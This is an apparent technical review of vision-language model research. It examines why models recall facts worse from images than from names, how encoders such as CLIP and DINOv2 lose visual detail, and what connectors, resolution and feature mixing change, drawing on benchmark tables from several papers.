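A wrong answer about the spouse has at least three possible causes. The model may not recognise Williams, may not know the fact, or may recognise Williams and know the fact but fail to connect the two. Comparing accuracy with pictures and with names does not separate these causes. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by about 8 to 28 percentage points when questions showed a cultural concept instead of naming it, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. But the models were also bad at identifying these concepts from images, so the drop does not measure recall alone.

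*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset designed to separate recognition from recall. It has 15,395 pictures of well-known entities, mostly celebrities but also landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each. The researchers first asked a model to name the entity in each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked each question twice, once naming the entity and once referring to the picture.

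| Model | Entities recognised | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B had the largest drop, almost 18 points. The drops are only roughly comparable across models, because each model answered questions only about the entities it recognised. Pictures can also hint at the answer, as when a national team's shirt suggests an athlete's native language. On paintings, Qwen2-VL did better with the picture (44.5%) than with the name (27.6%), apparently because the picture helped it guess. The table may therefore understate the problem.

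When asked to name the subject's spouse, parent or child, models often named the subject instead. They had identified the person but had not recalled the relative's name.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al., 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4V, with stricter controls. The researchers kept a question only if the model recognised the entity, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image such as random pixels. Average accuracy was 84.7% with the name and an uninformative image, but 42.1% with the picture and no name. These figures do not describe ordinary questions, because selecting questions the model had already answered correctly with the name favours a large gap.

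They also found a gap on a task that required no factual knowledge. The models had to solve sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", using handwritten digits they could recognise. The models got 98.7% right when the question included the digit and 31.3% right when they had to read it from the image. An explanation that applies only to stored facts is therefore incomplete.

### The two-hop account

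Earlier research found that text-only language models recall a fact in two stages. In the early layers, feed-forward networks at the tokens of a name such as "Eiffel Tower" add associated facts to the hidden states. In later layers, attention at the last token picks out the fact needed to answer the question.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that a model often cannot use the first stage when it starts from a picture. The model has to make two hops, from the picture to the entity and from the entity to the fact. If it completes the first hop only in the middle layers, the early feed-forward networks have already run without knowledge of the entity, and information cannot go back to an earlier layer.

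They tested 14 VLMs on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. As in PopVQA, they discarded a question if the VLM misidentified the entity, and they continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions. They compared each VLM with its backbone, the language model it was built from, which received the entity's name instead of a picture. The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns come from a second run in which the models reasoned in writing before answering.

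| VLM | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

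Without written reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with the picture than with the name. Three of those 11, including GPT-4o, have no separate backbone, so their comparison is between two forms of input to the same model. With 1,000 questions, some of the smaller differences, such as 30% against 28%, could be due to chance.

Some of the loss in the LLaVA models might come from fine-tuning, which could have damaged the language model's knowledge. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues found a similar drop from names to pictures when they tested both on the same VLM.

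### Evidence from inside the models

Venhoff and colleagues then estimated the importance of each layer in three LLaVA models with large losses, and in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To do this, they added noise to the tokens that identify the entity (the name in a language model, the visual tokens in a VLM) and used attribution patching.

In the language models, the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle to late layers at the last token mattered for recalling facts. The same two places mattered in Gemma and Qwen when they received a picture. In the LLaVA models, only the middle to late layers at the last token mattered. All the examples were questions the model had answered correctly, so LLaVA can evidently recall some facts without the early layers.

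Next, they trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, the probes did well at every layer. But the probes used the average hidden state of the question's tokens, so they show at which layer the object's identity reaches those tokens. The visual tokens could have contained it in earlier layers.

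For the most direct test, the researchers took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the VLM had got wrong and its backbone had got right. They ran the backbone on the entity's name, saved the outputs of its early feed-forward networks at the name's tokens, and patched these into the VLM as it processed the picture. The VLM's input has no tokens for the name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the patch would most favour the backbone's answer. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random.

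So the later layers of a LLaVA model can use these outputs if they receive them. However, the comparison with random positions somewhat favors the chosen position, because the search for it used the backbone's correct answer. The copied outputs may also already contain the fact, in which case the patch replaces recall entirely and would work regardless of why recall had failed.

If late recognition is the problem, back-patching should also help. It copies the visual tokens' hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, so that the early layers can process them again. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found that back-patching closed about a third of the gap between visual and textual versions of a task, averaged over several tasks and models. But in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, it corrected only 13% of the wrong answers, fewer than the random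 patch did.

That result is only weak evidence against the two-hop account because of the layers the researchers chose. In the two smaller LLaVA models, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, mostly before probe accuracy rises. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers copied the states into layers 13 to 23, well after the early feed-forward networks.

### Does earlier recognition help?

Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA models to name the entity in a picture, but replaced the picture's visual tokens at one layer at a time with those from a picture of another entity. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the model named the second entity when the tokens were replaced at any layer up to about layer 20. Beyond that layer, the answer switched abruptly to the original entity. The visual tokens therefore control the answer until well past the middle of the network, which would leave few layers for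 recalling a fact.

A second experiment froze the visual tokens, so that the text tokens attended to the same visual hidden states from a chosen layer up to layer 20. When the visual tokens were frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE with the SigLIP encoder still named almost half of the entities it normally recognised, and the version with CLIP named over 30%. For these entities, the visual tokens contained enough information to identify the entity before the language model processed them.

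If the gap came simply from late identification, it should be much smaller for such entities. The researchers split the entities by whether the model could still name them when the freeze began before layer 5:

| Model and entities | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, identified early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 41% |
| CLIP, identified late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 45% |
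| SigLIP, identified early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 44% |
| SigLIP, identified late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 50% |

For entities identified early, the drop was slightly larger in percentage points but slightly smaller as a share of the accuracy with the name. Most of the gap remained, so having the identity in the visual tokens early is not enough to close it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may still reach the question's tokens too late. Another possibility is that it arrives in a form that the early feed-forward networks cannot use. Those networks learned to respond to names, and Venhoff and colleagues found that the visual tokens of LLaVA models are almost perpendicular to the input vectors for words. Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens resemble the representations of words in a network's middle layers also supports this explanation. If it is right, adding layers after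 recognition would help less than making visual tokens more like names when they enter the network.

### Does LLaVA recall facts in its first layers?

Basu and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They traced where LLaVA-7B recalls facts to the feed-forward networks of layers 1 to 4, the part of the network that Venhoff and colleagues say LLaVA models fail to use. The difference may come from what each group changed in the input.

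Basu and colleagues' method, MultimodalCausalTrace, works as follows:

1. Show the model a photograph of the Space Needle, ask "Which city is this building located in?", and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Keep the photograph but replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes "Seattle" unlikely.
3. Copy the output of one layer, or of a few neighbouring layers, at one token from the first run into the second.
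4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Copying the early feed-forward outputs at the words that refer to the picture restored the answer. When the researchers traced the language model alone with a named entity, layers 4 to 7 mattered instead. This comparison is only approximate, because they had to copy five neighbouring layers at once in the language model, while a single layer was enough in LLaVA. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that copying several layers at once measures their combined effect.

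Both runs use the same photograph, and the visual tokens come before the question, so those tokens are identical in both runs. The copy has to undo the phrase "Taj Mahal". It could do this by restoring the instruction to use the picture, and the model could then identify the Space Needle and recall its city in later layers. In that case, an effect in layers 1 to 4 would show where the model processes the words "this building", and the model could still recognize the building late. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and neither group draws it.

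Some evidence supports this explanation. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) compares the effects of changing the name and changing the picture in questions about people. When the name changed, the effect of the feed-forward networks peaked in layers 0 to 5, at the name. When the picture changed, it peaked in layers 7 to 12, at the visual tokens. According to the paper, though, such tracing cannot show whether a layer stores an identity or merely passes it on. Cohen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B could still identify most entities when the text could not attend to the image in the first layers, although accuracy fell steadily as they blocked attention in more layers.

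The inference could still be wrong, because the words "this building" come after the image and can take up information about it in the first attention layer. Basu and colleagues report that, in that layer, the strongest contributions to these words came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. If those contributions contain the building's identity, the early feed-forward networks could be recalling the city. Neo and colleagues knocked out the last row of visual tokens and saw no effect, but they asked about visible objects, not facts.

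To decide between the two readings, researchers could copy the early outputs for "this building" from a run on a photograph of the Eiffel Tower into the run that shows the Space Needle and mentions the Taj Mahal. If the model answered "Paris", the copied outputs would have contained the tower's identity or the fact, whereas "Seattle" would mean they had supplied only the instruction to use the picture.

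Basu and colleagues also edited the model with an algorithm called MultEdit, which changes one matrix in an early feed-forward network. The algorithm optimises an output that makes the desired answer likely, then changes the matrix so that it produces this output from the hidden state at the words for the entity. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. It was 0.76 when they rephrased the question, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only about 1.5%.

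This is a useful way to correct a model, but it is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. Editing the middle or late layers also worked, though less well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already found that edits to text-only models can succeed in layers that tracing does not identify as important.

### What extensive training appears to change

In Venhoff and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost little or no accuracy when given pictures instead of names, and both used their early layers. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's training on images and text together and Qwen's fine-tuning on more than four trillion tokens. Such training could plausibly teach a model to produce visual tokens that the early feed-forward networks can use.

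Comparing finished models cannot prove this, because the other models also differ from the LLaVA models in their encoders, language models and training data, and only five VLMs went through the internal tests. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still lost 12 points. The encoder alone may matter little, because the two versions of LLaVA-MORE in PopVQA, which share a language model, had similar drops. A better test would be to follow one model through its multimodal training and check whether the gap closes as the model begins to use its early layers.

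A model that recalls facts no worse overall from pictures than from names may still process the two differently. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the components that process an entity when it is pictured and when it is named, including in Gemma-3-12B. They examined single neurons and attention heads, whereas Venhoff and colleagues scored whole layers, so Gemma may use the same early layers for both but different neurons within them.

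Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or with a picture. When the question named a building, Gemma-3-12B mostly followed the false statement and gave the country it had learned in training 2% of the time. That figure was 83% when the question showed a picture of the building instead.

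Early attention to the false statement suppressed the feed-forward networks that normally recall the fact when the entity was named, but when it was pictured, the model connected it to the statement too late for this to happen. Back-patching worked well here and brought the answers close to those for names. So Gemma can recall facts from pictures and still be slow to match a picture to a name in the text. The high probe accuracy in its early layers doesn't contradict this, because the probes had to distinguish 50 general kinds of object, which is probably easier than telling one building from another.

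Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, also found failures of recall in recent models. They tested four VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on a filtered part of PopVQA. In 14% to 21% of cases, the model passed a recognition check and got the question wrong, but answered correctly once the question named the entity. This count leaves out cases where the picture helped, so the overall loss could still be zero. The recognition check was also lenient, because the model only had to say whether the picture showed a particular entity, not come up with the name.

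### Writing the name down first

When a model writes "This is the Eiffel Tower" before it answers, the name passes through the early layers like any other text. Venhoff and colleagues tested whether this helps by asking models to describe the image, identify the entity and then answer. The last columns of their table show that this closed the gap for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o. It closed about half the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

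Better recall from the written name only partly explains the gain from reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points although it had almost no gap to close, so reasoning must also have helped in other ways. Reasoning also doesn't make models treat pictures and names alike. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiment with false statements, the difference remained large in all three models they asked to reason first.

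Models that routinely reason at length seem to fail mostly at the first hop, identifying the entity. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, on questions about entities in pictures. On average, 76% of the errors came from mistaking the entity for another one, and the models answered 85% of those questions correctly when given the name instead. Vo and colleagues found fewer recognition failures, but their yes/no check supplied the name, which Min and colleagues' models had to produce themselves.

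Min and colleagues also tested what kind of reasoning helps with recognition. They took questions that a model sometimes got right and interrupted its reasoning just before it first proposed a wrong entity. Adding more general description of the image at that point raised accuracy by 2 points, while adding a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised it by 13.

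## What do pre-trained vision encoders miss?

A VLM can recognise Saint Peter in a painting by his keys only if its vision encoder passes on enough detail to show them. Most encoders learned which details to keep before being connected to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 and many other VLMs use CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. If CLIP drops a detail entirely, the language model can only guess it.

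### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder adds an extra token that attends to all the patches, and turns its final hidden state into one summary vector for the whole image. The text encoder produces one vector for each caption. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and scales every vector to length 1. If u(i) is the vector of image i and v(j) the vector of caption j, the loss for image i is

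loss(i) = −log( exp(u(i) · v(i) / τ) / sum over j of exp(u(i) · v(j) / τ) )

The fraction is the probability of picking the image's own caption out of all N, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The temperature τ is a small learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. A second loss does the same for picking the right image for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two losses. This is called contrastive training because it contrasts each correct pair with all the wrong ones.

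Suppose an image shows a dog to the left of a sofa. If no other caption in the batch mentions a dog and a sofa, a vector that records just these two objects is enough to pick the right caption. Their positions matter only if the batch also contains an image with the dog on the right, and the captions mention the difference. An encoder that treats the two images alike then gives each correct caption a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size OpenAI used, this confusion adds only about 0.00004 to the average loss. Mistaking the number of birds on a wire or the direction a car is facing also adds little, and many captions don't mention such details.

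So the loss does little to make CLIP keep such details in its summary vector, but they may still be in the rest of its output. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors from the encoder's next-to-last layer, not the summary vector. The loss trains these patch vectors only indirectly, through their effect on the summary vector.

### What DINOv2 learns from images alone

DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learns without captions. Its training uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's summary of the image and the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student, so the loss acts on individual patches as well as on the whole image.

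DINOv2 is trained without captions, so they don't determine what it keeps, and it has to represent local detail well enough to fill in hidden patches. But its training still encourages it to ignore some visual information, such as which way a dog is facing, because the training procedure randomly mirrors some crops and changes their colours.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP with DINOv2 to look for details that CLIP misses. They searched two large image collections for what they called CLIP-blind pairs, images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. They reasoned that if CLIP gives two clearly different images nearly the same vector, it has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) describes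 almost the same search, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.55, for finding images that make VLMs hallucinate.

Tong and colleagues examined 150 image pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model earns a point on the resulting benchmark, MMVP, only if it answers correctly for both images of a pair, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. In late 2023, every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

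A model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair gets half the questions right but no complete pairs. Scores below chance therefore suggest that the models often failed to respond to the difference between the images, rather than guessing at random.

GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual pattern. Tong and colleagues then built a second test, MMVP-VLM, in which CLIP-type encoders match two images with two short descriptions. The table shows the share of pairs that LLaVA-1.5's encoder matched correctly, and the best result for each pattern among ten such encoders.

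| Visual pattern | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 40.0% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relations | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Written text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
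| Viewpoint and perspective | 33.3% | 53.3% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that larger encoders and more training data helped only with colour and state. That would fit the account of the loss, since captions often include a car's colour or whether a door is open, but rarely which way the car is facing. However, each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting scores for individual patterns. The same CLIP model scored 53.3% on colour with images of 224 × 224 pixels and 20.0% with 336 × 336, a difference of five pairs.

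Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with those of VLMs. The correlation was above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which they took as a sign that VLMs inherit CLIP's weaknesses. With nine points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. The correlation may also arise because some patterns are harder for any model. A VLM with a different encoder would be a useful control, because a similar correlation there could not come from CLIP.

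### One summary vector or 576 patch vectors

The similarity that defines a CLIP-blind pair compares summary vectors, but LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 patch vectors, which can differ considerably even when the summaries are nearly the same. Suppose an image has two patches, with vector a for a dog and vector b for a ball. Swapping the patches leaves their average, (a + b) / 2, unchanged, but the sequence (a, b) becomes (b, a). CLIP's summary is more complicated than an average, but it also compresses many vectors into one. The summaries themselves also differ. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the part of one summary vector that is perpendicular to the other is 31% as long as the whole vector.

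Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested whether this matters by comparing CLIP with VLMs that use the same encoder, kept frozen during training. One benchmark they used, What'sUp, has pairs of photographs that differ mainly in where one object is relative to another. The model has to choose between "left of" and "right of" for both photographs in a pair. CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. For the VLMs, they used the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption says.

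| Model | Output of the encoder used | Left/right pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Summary token | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Patch vectors | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained by Li, Koh and Du | Patch vectors | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained by Li, Koh and Du | Summary token | 8.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Patch vectors with position information | 22.3% |
| Random guessing | None | 25.0% |

The encoder kept the objects' positions, since LLaVA-1.5 could recover them from the patch vectors. A bias towards one answer can't explain the result, because a model that always outputs "left" gets no pairs right. The two retrained versions isolate the cause more clearly because they differ in which tokens the language model receives.

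Li, Koh and Du also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that, like CLIP, compares one vector for the image with one for each caption. It got 95.1% of the pairs right when the prompt for the image included the question. When the prompt only asked it to represent the image, it got none right, and its image vector was as uninformative as CLIP's. A single vector can therefore hold the relation if the model is given the question when it encodes the image.

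Their results also complicate the explanation based on CLIP's loss. If the only problem were a lack of confusable captions, adding them should help. But when they fine-tuned CLIP with captions in which "left" and "right" were swapped, keeping the image encoder frozen, its score on pairs fell to 1.0%. Training the image encoder as well didn't help when they tried it with SigLIP, a later encoder of the same type. They did only a small amount of fine-tuning, though, so the results don't show what would happen if such captions were common from the start of training.

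On a version of MMVP rewritten as statements to match with images, CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 36.0%, and a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 got 50.0%, all with the same frozen encoder. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the format and scoring differ. But they show that a VLM can get far more out of CLIP than CLIP's own matching does, and that the encoder allows higher accuracy than LLaVA-1.5 suggested. They don't show how much higher, because the half of the pairs that the Llama 3 model got wrong could reflect details that CLIP lost or details that the model failed to use.

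Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, also found evidence that models don't use all the information their encoders provide. The slant of a textured surface could be read from the encoder's features, but the models' answers clustered at a few values such as 0° and 45°.

### Can the language model repair poor visual tokens?

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, asked what happens if the encoder does a worse job than usual. They studied parts of people and animals, such as a cat's ear, because a patch of fur is hard to identify without the rest of the cat. Their 567 photographs contained 2,840 labelled parts. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens over each part and scored the position of the right word in the ranking of the vocabulary:

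score = 1 − log(rank) / log(size of the vocabulary)

Each part's score is the highest among the tokens covering it. In a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. In normal operation, the average score was about 0.8 or more for both LLaVA-1.5 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) and for BakLLaVA, which uses a different language model.

They then used attention knockout to cut the part off from the rest of the image:

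1. When they blocked this attention only in the language model, the scores fell slightly. The encoder had already combined the part with its surroundings.
2. When they blocked it in both the encoder and the language model, the scores collapsed for most parts. A person's leg was an exception, presumably because it is recognisable by itself.
3. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way. The language model had used its own attention to supply the missing context.

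The language model can thus do some of the encoder's work when the encoder's output is weak, so the VLM does not necessarily inherit the encoder's weaknesses. This fits the finding that the early layers of the language model do that work in encoder-free models.

This repair depends on information that the encoder preserves, however. Takishita and colleagues removed context from the part's tokens, but the encoder still received the part's pixels, and the surrounding tokens still represented the rest of the animal, so the language model could combine the two. If the encoder had dropped the red of a traffic light from every visual token, the language model would have had no information about that color to use. The scores may also overstate how well the model identifies parts. The researchers ranked only words for parts that were present, so a token that made all the words for parts of a cat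 more likely would have scored well without distinguishing an ear from a tail.

### What changes between the encoder's layers

A detail may be present in one layer of the encoder and harder to use in a later one. Wang, Gao and Sang (2024), in *VaLiD*, gave VLMs the patch vectors from earlier encoder layers in place of the usual ones. They used AMBER, a benchmark that extends POPE to attributes and relations, and calculated an encoding distortion rate:

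distortion rate = wrong answers that become right with an earlier layer / all wrong answers

They grouped neighbouring layers and reported a rate for each group. The highest rate for any group was 69% in InstructBLIP, 34% in LLaVA-1.5 and 15% in Qwen-VL. They concluded that the encoders had captured the right information and then distorted it.

The rates are weak evidence that earlier layers are better, because on a yes/no question, anything that flips a wrong answer makes it right, including damage to the image. Showing that they are better would also require counting how many right answers became wrong. The samples were small, too. The percentages match counts out of only 113 wrong answers for LLaVA-1.5, 62 for InstructBLIP and 67 for Qwen-VL.

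*Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) provides better evidence that processing inside the encoder contributes to hallucination. In the encoders it examines, attention is spread widely in the early layers, concentrates on a few tokens in the middle layers and spreads out again later. Kim and colleagues replaced the value vectors of the quarter of tokens that received the least attention in the middle layers with the average for the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 30.8%, while F1, which measures how well the captions covered the objects, barely changed (74.2 to 74.1).

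Replacing a random quarter of the tokens lowered the share of captions with a hallucination to 39.6%, so more than a third of the effect didn't depend on choosing the least attended ones. By contrast, multiplying the contribution of the least attended tokens by five raised the share to 57.6% and lowered F1 to 34.7. An encoder can therefore cause errors by passing on misleading content as well as by leaving something out.

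### Losses at the connector

The connector comes next, and it can also lose information. In LLaVA, it maps each patch vector of 1,024 numbers to a longer one, so it has room to keep everything. Other connectors compress the image into fewer vectors. Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four neighbouring patches into one, and the connector of Idefics2, another open-weight VLM, reduces 576 vectors to 64.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured the effect in two ways. For each image, they found its k nearest neighbours in a collection, before and after the connector, and calculated the share that stayed the same:

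overlap = neighbours found both before and after / k

They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. A large error suggests that the connector has lost information. The table gives the overlap for photographs of birds, how often a photograph's five nearest neighbours included another bird of the same species, and the reconstruction error for MSCOCO photographs.

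| Model | Overlap | Search before connector | Search after connector | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

Qwen2.5-VL kept almost none of the neighbours, yet the search worked more than twice as well after its connector. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of lost information. For example, a connector that multiplied the same number in every vector by ten would change which images are neighbours but lose nothing, since dividing by ten would undo it. The search results are more meaningful, and they show some loss in LLaVA and Idefics2, at least in how easily a simple comparison of vectors finds the species.

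Qwen2.5-VL had the highest reconstruction error, but this doesn't show that its connector lost the most information, because Li, Tang and colleagues used a simple network for LLaVA and a transformer for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error on another set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the connector was the same. Reconstruction may also have failed for Qwen2.5-VL, whose error was near 1. They had rescaled the vectors by their average and standard deviation, so if the errors are averages per number, a network that always predicted the average vector would also have an error near 1. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the connector's losses from the limits of the reconstruction network.

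Comparing patches within one model avoids part of this problem. Li, Tang and colleagues used questions that blind and partially sighted people had asked about their own photographs, with the region containing the answer marked in each photograph. LLaVA and Idefics2 answered less accurately when the patches in that region had larger reconstruction errors. In LLaVA, errors elsewhere in the image did not reduce accuracy. In one example, a person asked for the fifth number in a photograph. The correct answer was 8, but LLaVA answered 18, and several patches over the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. However, patches with large errors may also be blurred or unusual, which would make them hard to reconstruct and hard to read regardless of the connector.

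Reconstruction also measures something different from what a language model can use. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples with an encoder whose output can be turned back into an image. In one, the author's name on a book cover was unreadable in the reconstructed image, but the VLM named the author correctly. In the other, the title was clear in the reconstruction, but the VLM got it wrong.

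### When fine-tuning the encoder makes it worse

LLaVA-1.5 keeps its encoder frozen, but many later VLMs continue to train theirs. Further training could teach the encoder to keep details needed to answer questions, and it could also make the encoder worse at what it already did well.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared the original SigLIP encoder with the fine-tuned version in LLaVA-OneVision 7B on the six tasks they used to measure value vectors. The original did better on all six, by 2 to 8 points. The largest gap was in outlining objects of a named class, where the original scored 59.1 and the fine-tuned version scored 51.1. The language model's later processing made up for the loss on only three tasks.

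However, they measured the fine-tuned encoder after the connector and the original without one, so the loss could have happened in the encoder or the connector. Measuring the fine-tuned encoder's output before the connector would settle this. Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily reduce what a VLM can do with an image. Li, Tang and colleagues suspect that continued training of the encoder is one reason Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens worked so well in the search for birds.

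### More pixels

Shrinking an image removes some details before the encoder receives it. If a lamp is 20 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel-wide photograph, shrinking the photograph to 336 pixels leaves the lamp about three pixels wide, and shrinking it to 512 leaves it about five. A higher resolution also gives the language model more visual tokens if the patches stay the same size.

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested this in a comparison of 70 frozen encoders. They paired each with three small language models in turn and trained every pair the same way. The table shows one encoder, a version of SigLIP 2, at three resolutions with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

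| Benchmark | 256 pixels | 384 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 17.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 37.8 | 45.3 | 47.8 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 52.5 | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| POPE (presence of objects) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Higher resolution helped most with reading, where a few pixels can distinguish one letter from another. It helped less on GQA and did not improve POPE scores. The drop in POPE score at 512 pixels may be due to chance in one training run, but the score was also lower at 512 pixels than at 256 with Qwen3-1.7B.

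Tong and colleagues had found the same limit with CLIP-blind pairs. Raising the resolution of the original LLaVA from 224 to 336 pixels changed its MMVP score only from 5.5% to 6.0%. One would expect this if the images in a pair differ in something large, such as the direction a dog is facing. More pixels help when a detail is too small to make out, but they don't make the encoder more likely to represent orientation.

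### Mixing in DINOv2

If CLIP and DINOv2 keep different details, a VLM could use both. Tong and colleagues call this a mixture of features. Their simplest version adds the patch vectors of the two encoders before the connector:

mixed vector = α × CLIP vector + (1 − α) × DINOv2 vector

They trained the original LLaVA with different mixtures and tested it on MMVP and the LLaVA benchmark, which measures how well a model follows instructions about images.

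| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | LLaVA benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Increasing the share of DINOv2 features improved MMVP scores up to a point, but made the model steadily worse at following instructions. This is probably because CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors are already organised around things people describe in words and are easier for a language model to use. DINOv2 learned without text, so the connector and the language model have more to learn in a fairly short training run.

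To avoid this drawback, Tong and colleagues gave each encoder its own connector and interleaved the two sets of visual tokens, keeping tokens from the same place in the image together. The original LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5 to 16.7, and its score for following instructions rose slightly, to 82.8. Interleaving doubled the number of visual tokens at that resolution.

The benefit was much smaller for LLaVA-1.5. Its MMVP score rose from 24.7 to 28.0, a difference of five pairs, while its instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 82.7. MMVP also favours DINOv2, because DINOv2 represents the two images in every pair differently. On two general benchmarks, the mixture did about as well as the ordinary model.

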